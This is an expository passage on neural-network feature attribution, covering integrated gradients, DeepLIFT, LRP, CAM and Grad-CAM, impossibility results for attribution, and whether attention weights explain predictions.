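Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise analysts to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they chose the black background. For DNA, they replaced each letter with the average frequencies of A, C, G and T, or shuffled the sequence several times and averaged the results.

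A zero that means nothing in particular is a poor baseline. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this by adding a constant to the input data in a way that had no effect on the model. Suppose someone records the first feature as u = x₁ + 1 and rewrites the network to match:

f = 1 − ReLU(2 − u − x₂)

Every case gets the same output as before, but the input (2, 1) is now (3, 1), and integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives 3/2 and 1/2 instead of 2/3 and 1/3. The total is now 2 instead of 1 because the new (0, 0) corresponds to the old (−1, 0), where the output is −1.

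Kindermans and colleagues found that such a shift made many methods give misleading results, and proposed that a reliable method should be unaffected by it. The gradient passes this test, since adding a constant doesn't change any slope. Integrated gradients passes if the analyst moves the baseline along with the data, to (1, 0) in the new units, so it fails mostly when analysts use a baseline of zero out of habit.

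### The choice of path

Many paths lead from the baseline to the input. If x₁ rises from 0 to 2 first, the output reaches 1 before x₂ has moved, so x₁ is credited with the whole change. If x₂ rises first, x₂ gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each input 1/2, its Shapley value for this baseline. The straight-line path gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂. All of these divisions are complete, since the shares add up to the change in output.

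Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line with axioms, which are properties that they think any good division should have:

- **Sensitivity**: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero share. The gradient fails this when the output has saturated.
- **Implementation invariance**: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same shares.
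- **Dummy**: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- **Linearity**: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its shares.
- **Symmetry**: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal shares.

A theorem from economics about sharing a project's cost shows that any method that satisfies completeness, implementation invariance, the dummy property and linearity must add up slopes along a path, or average such sums over several paths. Among single paths, only the straight line always preserves symmetry. But Shapley values, which average over paths that change one feature at a time, also satisfy all the axioms.

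Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the first feature 1 and the second 0, while Shapley values give them 1/2 each. Integrated gradients gives everything to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the output equally because it would have stayed at 0 if either feature had. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one of these results is "somewhat subjective".

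Many researchers have recently looked for paths that give less noisy maps. The straight line from a black image brightens everything at the same rate, so fine texture appears as early as the outline of the object, and networks react erratically to faint texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to write the difference between the image and the baseline as a sum of simple patterns. Their path introduces the largest patterns first and the smallest last.

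They scored the maps with two tests. The first added pixels to an image in order of importance, and the second deleted them in the same order. The score is the network's average confidence in the first test minus its average confidence in the second, so higher is better. These are the scores for three networks on ImageNet photographs. Blur integrated gradients, an older variant, starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it.

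| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The new path took only 16% longer than the straight line, at 1.21 seconds per image against 1.05. It had the best score in seven of the nine combinations of network and dataset that Kim and colleagues tried. In a small study on text, though, it came close to ordinary integrated gradients only when they set it to follow nearly the same straight path.

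They stress that their mathematical argument for the path is about reconstructing the image efficiently and doesn't guarantee that the shares are faithful to the network. The order in which the patterns appear depends only on the image and the baseline, so a tidy map alone is weak evidence of faithfulness.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, gets its shares from one backward pass instead of dozens. It first runs the network on both the baseline and the input and records how much each neuron changes. On the way back, it replaces the slope of each ReLU with a multiplier:

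multiplier = change in the neuron's activation / change in the neuron's input

The weights between neurons work as in ordinary backpropagation. In the example with baseline (0, 0), the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −2, a change of −3, and the activation falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The multiplier is the ratio of these changes, 1/3, although the ReLU's slope at the input is 0. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each unit of x₁ or x₂ contributes (−1) × 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3 to the output. The shares of x₁ and x₂ are 2/3 and 1/3, the same as those from integrated gradients.

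In a network with one hidden layer, the two methods always agree. The sum that enters each neuron changes at a constant rate along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the average slope of the ReLU equals the multiplier. In the small network used earlier to illustrate gradients, the logit s_A is 7 at (4, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), both methods divide it into 8.8 and −1.8. Gradient times input gave 12 and −1, which add up to 7 only with the intercept of −4.

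Leaving out such intercepts also avoids sudden jumps. For a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10 as x passes 10, with −10 going to the bias. With a baseline of 0, the share DeepLIFT assigns to x rises continuously from 0.

In deeper networks, DeepLIFT can give two answers for one function. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed these two networks, which have the same output for every input:

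f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both f and g. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g, because the −1 is in a different layer. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that the scores of such a method may reflect the network's architecture. This is a fault if the goal is to explain the function the model computes, but an engineer studying how a particular network reaches its output might tolerate it.

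The multiplier can also miss the contribution of a feature that acts jointly with another. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), it assigns the whole output to x₁, the smaller feature, as integrated gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel. It splits the change in a neuron's input into positive and negative parts, measures each part's effect with and without the other, and averages the two results. In this example, it assigns 1/2 to each feature, as Shapley values do.

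They tested the rules on simulated DNA sequences containing motifs, short patterns that two proteins bind to. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether a sequence contained both motifs. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT with the first rule sometimes gave a clearly present motif a share of zero or less, but RevealCancel never did.

In a test on handwritten digits, they erased up to 20% of the pixels to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. RevealCancel again worked best for choosing the pixels. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation is uncommon in digit classifiers and that the extra computation helped little there.

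An attribution method can divide either the probability or the logit among the inputs. Suppose the logit is x₁ + x₂ and the baseline is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. At (50, 0) the probability is almost 1, and x₁ gets a share of 0.5. At (100, 100) the probability is still almost 1, so each feature gets only 0.25, even though x₁ has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore divide the logit. With several classes, they subtract each feature's average share over all classes, which removes anything that raises every logit equally. This subtraction also answers the objection that Srinivas and Fleuret later raised to logit gradients.

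### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, needs no baseline input. It starts with the output itself, calls that number relevance, and passes it back one layer at a time. Under its conservation rule, the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total, apart from any that biases absorb. A neuron j with relevance Rⱼ divides it among its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed to its sum:

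Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ ± ε)] · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of input i, wᵢⱼ is its weight, and zⱼ is the sum that enters neuron j. The small number ε, which takes the sign of zⱼ, prevents division by zero and absorbs a little relevance. It absorbs the largest fraction from neurons whose contributions nearly cancel.

In a ReLU network, this epsilon rule reduces to gradient times input when ε is close to zero. Suppose each neuron's relevance equals its activation times the slope of the output with respect to it, as is true at the output. The activation of each neuron that is on then cancels with zⱼ in the formula. This leaves aᵢ times the sum of weights times slopes, which is input i's activation times its own slope. Repeating this down to the first layer gives each network input a share equal to its value times its gradient. These shares add up to the output if the network has no biases.

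LRP with the epsilon rule therefore has the same weakness as gradient times input. In the example at (2, 1), the hidden neuron is off, so LRP assigns the entire relevance of 1 to the constant 1 in the formula and none to either feature.

Biases also matter for the equivalent networks f and g. If each bias is assigned its own share of the relevance, the epsilon rule gives 3 and −1 for both networks. If the rule ignores biases when dividing relevance, it matches DeepLIFT, which gives f and g different attributions. This explains how LRP can fail implementation invariance, as Sundararajan and colleagues reported, even though gradient times input never does.

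Rules that conserve relevance can divide it very differently. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4 to a neuron whose sum and relevance are both 1. With a tiny ε, the epsilon rule gives them 5 and −4. The alpha-beta rule, another common choice, divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. With α = 2 and β = 1 the inputs get 2 and −1, and with α = 1 and β = 0 they get 1 and 0.

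Methods often disagree about the same prediction because they can use different baselines, paths and rules. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. They recommend that anyone who publishes attributions also report which choices they made.

### Relevance propagation in transformers

Transformers, the networks used in language models and many image classifiers, contain two operations that break conservation. Layer normalisation rescales a token's activations using their mean and spread. Attention mixes information between tokens using weights that it recomputes for each input. Neither operation has the fixed weights that the LRP formula needs.

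Early applications avoided the problem by covering only part of the network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped the backward pass at the attention heads, the parallel units that mix information between tokens, and ranked the heads by relevance. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some early versions applied LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the ordinary neuron layers between them.

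One remedy treats the attention weights and the normalisation statistics as constants for the given input, so relevance flows only through the information that attention mixes. The result shows which tokens' content the network used, but not how the tokens affected the attention weights. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) also sends relevance through the calculation of those weights. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes AttnLRP scores in a single backward pass, multiplying the input by a gradient calculated with modified rules for attention, normalisation and the nonlinear functions.

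*Playing the Network Backward* compares these methods on an image transformer, ViT-B/16, using 565 photographs with known object outlines. It also introduces a variant of the alpha-beta rule that concentrates relevance on the strongest routes through the network. In the table, the first score measures how much of the attribution falls inside the object's outline. The second tracks the network's score as the top-ranked pixels are altered one by one, so a lower number means the map found pixels that mattered to the network's score. LRP-γ is a version of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions.

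| Method | Attribution inside the object | Score after altering top pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Concentrated alpha-beta rule | 0.711 | 7.48 |

The new rule puts the most attribution on the object, but AttnLRP is better at finding the pixels that matter to the network. Tuning the new rule to find those pixels improved its score on that test to 6.78, still worse than AttnLRP's. A network can use the background as evidence, and a rule that concentrates relevance on the object may hide this.

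### An impossibility theorem

People often take a feature's share to show how the output would change if the feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

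When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's share to be f(x) − f(baseline), whatever the slope at x. With x = 1 and a baseline of 0, the share is f(1) − f(0).

| Function | Share | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |
| Rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily | 1 | −1 |

The feature's share is 1 in every row, but raising the feature would increase the output in the first row, leave it unchanged in the second and lower it in the third. The same slope can also occur with any share, because a function with a slope of 1 around x = 1 can take any value at the baseline. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all give the same share here, so switching between them wouldn't reveal these differences.

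The theorem extends this to many features. It covers methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP qualify. It makes two assumptions:

- The baseline, or at least some of the examples in it if there are several, lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
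- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any given way near x and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Bilodeau and colleagues describe the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature near x, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability h. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that for any such test

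specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip that ignores the model achieves equality, with 50% for both.

The proof follows directly from the freedom shown in the one-feature example. Given one model that rises near x and one that falls, we can bend both far from x so that every feature's share is zero in both models. The user then sees the same attributions for both and must reject with the same probability h. Specificity is therefore at most 1 − h and sensitivity at most h, so their sum is at most 1.

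This is a worst-case result, and shares may be more reliable for trained networks than for the models in the proof. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that the sign of a share can also mislead on average. For example, for the function ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and baseline values with mean 0 and mean square 3/4, the share is a/4 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ whenever a is between 1/2 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

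### Tests on trained networks

To find out whether real networks cause the same trouble, Bilodeau and colleagues used eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering wine, credit approval, chess, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone. Three were sets of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and took 20 test examples. For each feature they tested, they changed its value by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output, which gave them the right answers to two questions:

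- Does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it?
- Does changing the feature affect the output more than changing most other features does?

They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions alone. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. An all-zero baseline for integrated gradients was generally worse than one that set every feature to its minimum, but both often did no better than chance. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on the images.

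The results for tables are more informative than those for images, because the researchers treated each pixel as a feature, and few people want to know what happens when one pixel changes slightly. The experiment doesn't show whether attributions are useful for understanding larger parts of an image.

The researchers' alternative is to run the model on changed inputs and look at the outputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the question is whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. If the output never moves, this test never raises a false alarm. If it does move by that much, the chance that n random queries detect it is, by their formula,

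1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01/0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ,

or 92% for five queries. The cost grows exponentially when several features can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels where a watermark might appear, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

### What the theorem leaves standing

In a linear model, an input's share is its coefficient times its distance from the baseline, so dividing the share by that distance gives the slope exactly. In any smooth model, the gradient correctly gives the effect of very small changes, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't a complete method. Knowledge about the model can also help. If a lender's model is built so that its output can never fall as income rises, a positive share for an above-baseline income at least agrees with the direction of the effect, although the output may be flat at the applicant's own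 income.

The theorem also doesn't make the shares wrong as an account of the difference from the baseline. An insurer that wants to explain why one customer's premium is $200 higher than a typical customer's needs amounts that add up to $200. But a customer who wants a lower premium may not be able to work out from those amounts what change would reduce it.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven showed in 2022 that attributions that provide this kind of advice, known as recourse, can't also be robust. An attribution is robust if it changes only gradually as the input changes. Suppose a lender approves requests below $10,000 or above $20,000, under two different schemes. The nearest amount that would be approved is lower for an applicant who asks for $14,900 and higher for one who asks for $15,100. If the score is negative when the applicant should ask for less, positive when they should ask for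 more, and changes gradually in between, it must be zero somewhere. An applicant at that point gets no advice, even though a request below $10,000 or above $20,000 would be approved.

Bilodeau and colleagues note that the result by Fokkema and colleagues concerns inputs where the best direction switches, while their own applies to any input if the class of models is rich enough. But the earlier result also covers some methods that aren't complete, because it relies on gradual change rather than completeness.

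### Features that act together

Even a user who asks only about removing features, and not about small changes, can run into trouble when features act together. Suppose the output is x₁x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Restoring either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and restoring both raises it to 1. If the shares are a and b, their total error over these three cases is

|a| + |b| + |1 − a − b|,

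which is at least 1 whatever a and b are. A single share of 1 for the pair has no error at all, provided that it counts only when both features are present.

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, proved lower bounds of this kind for larger products and for sums of two overlapping products. In their computations, the smallest possible total error grew exponentially with the number of features. They also proved that if the function is a sum of m products, at most m groups of features are enough to describe every insertion and deletion without error. They call the features in a group correlated, but the proofs depend on the function multiplying those features together, not on correlation in the data.

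Their method builds the groups into the model. One trained component selects up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the image patches or words. An existing network makes a prediction from each group separately, and another trained component gives each prediction a weight. The final output is the weighted sum of these predictions, so the groups' contributions add up to it exactly, with no baseline or path to choose. These contributions describe the new combined model, but not the original network applied to the whole input. A group's contribution also doesn't show which of its patches or words mattered, or how the network combined them.

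## Heat maps from internal layers: class activation maps and attention weights

The attribution methods described so far trace an output back to individual input values. An analyst can also stop partway and display values from inside the network, usually those of the last convolutional layer in an image classifier or the attention weights in a language model.

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. Each filter responds to one pattern and produces a grid of activations, called a channel or feature map, that shows how strongly the pattern appears at each place. In the last convolutional layer, the patterns can be as large as a dog's ear, and the grid still shows where they are. The layers after it usually combine the activations from all places.

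### Class activation maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that end simply. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each channel over its whole grid, a step called global average pooling. It then computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of these averages.

Suppose the grid has only four cells and there are two channels. One channel, for ears, is 8 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere. The other, for wheels, is 4 in the bottom right cell and 0 elsewhere. Their averages are 2 and 1. If the class "dog" has weights of 3 and −2, its logit is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. The same logit results from applying the weights first and averaging afterwards:

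map(x, y) = w₁A₁(x, y) + w₂A₂(x, y) + …

Here Aₖ(x, y) is the activation of channel k at position (x, y). The map, called a class activation map (CAM), has 24 in the top left, −8 in the bottom right and 0 in the other two cells. Its average is again 4. Apart from any bias, the CAM divides the logit exactly among the positions in the last convolutional layer. Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. As with logit gradients, subtracting another class's map removes whatever raises both logits equally.

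Most popular networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers, in which every neuron has a separate weight for each of its inputs. Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers with global average pooling and trained the networks further, which in most cases lowered accuracy by 1–2%. AlexNet's error rate rose more, from 42.6% to 51.1%, but they brought it down to 44.9% by adding two convolutional layers.

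They tested the maps by drawing a box around the largest region where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum. On a standard test of locating objects, their best network had an error rate of 42.9%, compared with 46.4% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. Choosing the boxes more carefully reduced the error to 37.1%, close to the 34.2% error of an AlexNet trained on the objects' positions.

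### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild the network. Their method replaces the weights of the final layer with average gradients:

1. Run the network on the image and keep the channels of the last convolutional layer.
2. Backpropagate from the logit of the chosen class to that layer, which gives a slope for every cell of every channel.
3. Average the slopes within each channel k to get one number, αₖ.
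4. Multiply each channel by its αₖ, add the results cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero with a ReLU.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it over the image as colours.

In a network with global average pooling, every cell of a channel has the same slope, so averaging the slopes loses no information and, before the ReLU, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM up to a constant factor. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the evidence in favour of the class, and found that Grad-CAM located objects less well without it. The ReLU also hides evidence against the class, such as the −8 for the wheel in the example above.

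On VGG-16, a network with several fully connected layers, the top prediction's box was wrong for 56.5% of images with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with plain gradients. The rebuilt VGG with CAM had an error rate of 57.2%, and it also classified less accurately. When five predictions were allowed per image, CAM had a slightly lower error rate than Grad-CAM, 45.1% compared with 46.4%.

Grad-CAM also separates classes better than methods that propagate gradients back to the pixels. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gives nearly the same saliency map for either animal. Grad-CAM highlights the cat for the class "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer".

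The maps are coarse because the last convolutional layer has a coarse grid. In VGG-16, this grid has 14 × 14 cells for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels. Enlarging the grid blends neighbouring cells into smooth patches but adds no detail. A cell's activation also depends on pixels well outside its own square, since each convolution takes in neighbouring cells from the layer before. A bright patch over a dog's ear therefore shows where the evidence is located in the grid, but some of that evidence may come from the rest of the head.

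Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from them are much worse at separating the classes. To get sharper pictures, they multiplied the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation. The resulting method, Guided Grad-CAM, picks out the stripes of the tiger cat. Its fine detail comes entirely from guided backpropagation, which is poor at showing what affects the class. Guided Grad-CAM fails the randomization tests described in the next section, which Grad-CAM passes.

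### Why averaging the gradients can mislead

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that Grad-CAM can highlight places that contributed nothing to the score. The third step causes this error. In a network that goes straight from the last convolutional layer to the logits through one fully connected layer, each cell has its own weight. Here is a single channel with four cells, whose weights average 1.

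| Cell | Activation | Weight | Activation × average weight (Grad-CAM) | Activation × own weight (HiResCAM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The logit is 7. Grad-CAM is brightest in the top left, where the weight is zero, so the activation there doesn't affect the logit. Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own slope, which gives values that add up to 7.

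A map is exact if, before any ReLU or rescaling for display, it gives each cell's contribution to the logit, up to a constant factor and apart from the bias. Whether a map is exact depends on the network's final layers.

| Layers after the last convolution | CAM | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one linear layer | exact | exact | exact |
| One fully connected layer | not available | can mislead | exact |
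| Several fully connected layers | not available | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Many common networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, are in the first row, so the choice of method makes no difference at their last convolutional layer. VGG-16 is in the third row, where HiResCAM amounts to gradient times input with that layer as the input. Saturation can affect it in the same way as it affects gradient times input.

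To measure how much Grad-CAM maps differ from the exact maps HiResCAM produces, Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet and a DenseNet to end in one fully connected layer and trained them on photographs of 20 kinds of object. The maps differed for every kind, most of all for aeroplanes and birds. Draelos and Carin also showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers, who usually found the Grad-CAM highlight bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, workers judged the Grad-CAM highlight bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM highlight bigger in 14%. The Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' true outlines.

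A correct map can overlap badly with the object. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, for example, a correct map highlights the tracks instead of the train. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap can't measure the quality of an explanation method. But if a map is already proved exact, its overlap with the object can show whether the network relies on the object or on its surroundings. In one of their chest scans, Grad-CAM wrongly suggested that a network had used the heart and body wall to find a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM showed that it had used the lungs.

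The same ambiguity affects a comparison by Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. They applied Grad-CAM and four other methods to 11 networks of different sizes, including transformers, and compared the maps with regions that people had marked. In most comparisons, maps from larger networks matched the marked regions no better. Some networks classified well although their maps barely overlapped those regions. Overlap alone can't show whether these networks used something outside the regions or the maps were wrong.

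### What an attention weight measures

Attention lets a network combine information from different positions in a text or an image. In a transformer, each attention head gives every token three vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head compares that token's query q with every key kⱼ, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and adds up the value vectors vⱼ in those proportions:

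αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Here d is the number of entries in a key. If two tokens have scores q·k/√d of 2.2 and 0, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so they are easy to display as shading over a text.

An attention weight is the proportion in which one head in one layer mixes in a token's value vector. The size of the token's contribution also depends on the length of that vector. If one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5, their contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5. A heat map of the weights would show the first token as nine times as important, although the second contributes more than five times as much. The weight also doesn't show the vector's direction or whether later layers use it.

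In the higher layers, a vector no longer clearly belongs to one word. The vector at the position of "bank" may contain mostly information about "river" that an earlier layer mixed in, so a high attention weight on that position doesn't necessarily mean that the word "bank" mattered.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights show which words are responsible for a prediction. Its main models were recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction.

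They first compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. The rank correlation with gradients was about 0.37 for IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about hockey or baseball. When they replaced the recurrent part with a simpler one that handles each word separately, the correlation for film reviews rose to 0.65. They didn't treat gradients or deletion as the correct answer, but on most datasets the two agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either.

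Next they changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights at random often barely affected the output. For each text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the network had put most of its attention on "waste". The search found weights that shifted it to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

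This can happen because, in a recurrent network, each word's vector also carries information about the words around it, so many vectors may lead to the same prediction. Suppose the vectors of two words, taken alone, would give logits of −4.5 and −4.7. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a logit of −4.52, and swapping them gives −4.68. Both correspond to a probability of about 1%. In one medical task, however, detecting diabetes from hospital records, a few words are decisive. When the network predicted diabetes, moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

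Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the altered weights did not come from any model. A trained network computes its attention with parts that were trained together with the rest of the network, while Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights by hand, one text at a time. A second set of weights also doesn't make the first set false if one wants *an* explanation rather than the only one. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and many different weighted averages of 179 vectors can lead to the same yes-or-no answer.

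"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests for deciding whether attention is informative in a given case. One is to train the network with equal weights on all words. On news articles this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights made little difference there. For diabetes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test is to retrain the network from several random starting points and see how much the attention weights vary. They varied a great deal for records without diabetes, which makes the altered weights of Jain and Wallace less surprising.

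A third test passes the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately, and measures how well that network classifies. The fourth trains a new network, the adversary, to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores with weights from different sources. SST is a set of single sentences labelled as positive or negative.

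| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on the anaemia dataset, the original weights were much more useful than the adversary's, so they are not arbitrary. This shows that the words with high weights are good evidence of the class for some classifier, but not that the original network based its prediction on them.

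On that second question, the adversary's results support Jain and Wallace. The adversary matched the original model's accuracy on all four datasets with clearly different attention, though the difference was less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's results. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that this should worry anyone who wants a faithful account of how a network connects input to output. They maintained that attention can still offer a plausible account, one that makes sense to people, and that only tests with people could show whether it does.

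In 2020, *The elephant in the interpretability room* suggested that people who want to find out which input words mattered should use methods designed for that purpose, such as gradient and attribution methods, instead of attention. These methods have faults of their own, but they cover the whole route from the input to the output.

### Adding lengths and following layers

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured attention by the length of the weighted vector, ‖αⱼf(xⱼ)‖, instead of the weight αⱼ alone. Here f(xⱼ) is the value vector after the head's final transformation. In the example above, the lengths are 0.09 and 0.5.

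Kobayashi and colleagues applied it to BERT, a language model with 144 attention heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives very high weights to the marker that separates two passages. They found that the marker's vectors are short where its weights are high, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the marker contributes little. For ordinary words there was almost no such relation. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, which the weights did not show.

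Translation allows a check against human judgement, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. In the best layer of a translation network, matching words by attention weight had an error rate of 29.8%, compared with 25.0% for matching by vector length and 28.4% for an established word-alignment program. The error rates averaged over all layers were much higher, at 68.5% for attention weight and 60.4% for vector length. Vector length also ignores direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions both look important even though they cancel.

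Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, dealt with the mixing of words across layers. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer into one table of weights, W. A transformer adds each layer's input to its output, so they combine W with the identity matrix I, which stands for each position keeping its own content, and then multiply the layers together:

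A = 0.5W + 0.5I

rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

For example, a two-word text might pass through two layers in which each position attends entirely to the other. After the first layer, both positions already contain half of each word, so rollout gives each word 0.5. The top layer's attention alone would suggest that the first position depends only on the second word.

A variant, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each word to the output. Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and compared the effect on the prediction with the word's attention score. In the top layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a larger model that classifies sentiment, they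 compared the scores with gradients instead, and none of the three correlations exceeded 0.14.

Rollout ignores the lengths of the value vectors and all the neuron layers between the attention layers, and it assumes that every position keeps exactly half of its content. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only to describe what the multiplied tables encode, not what happens to the network's activations. Rollout also ignores the output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout, unlike Grad-CAM, produces the same map whichever class the analyst asks about. Relevance propagation for transformers, described in the previous section, avoids both problems but requires a backward pass.

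### Attention sinks in large language models

In the transformers that chatbots run on, which generate text from left to right, many attention heads direct much of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the share at 20–50% in some cases, even when the token only marks the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

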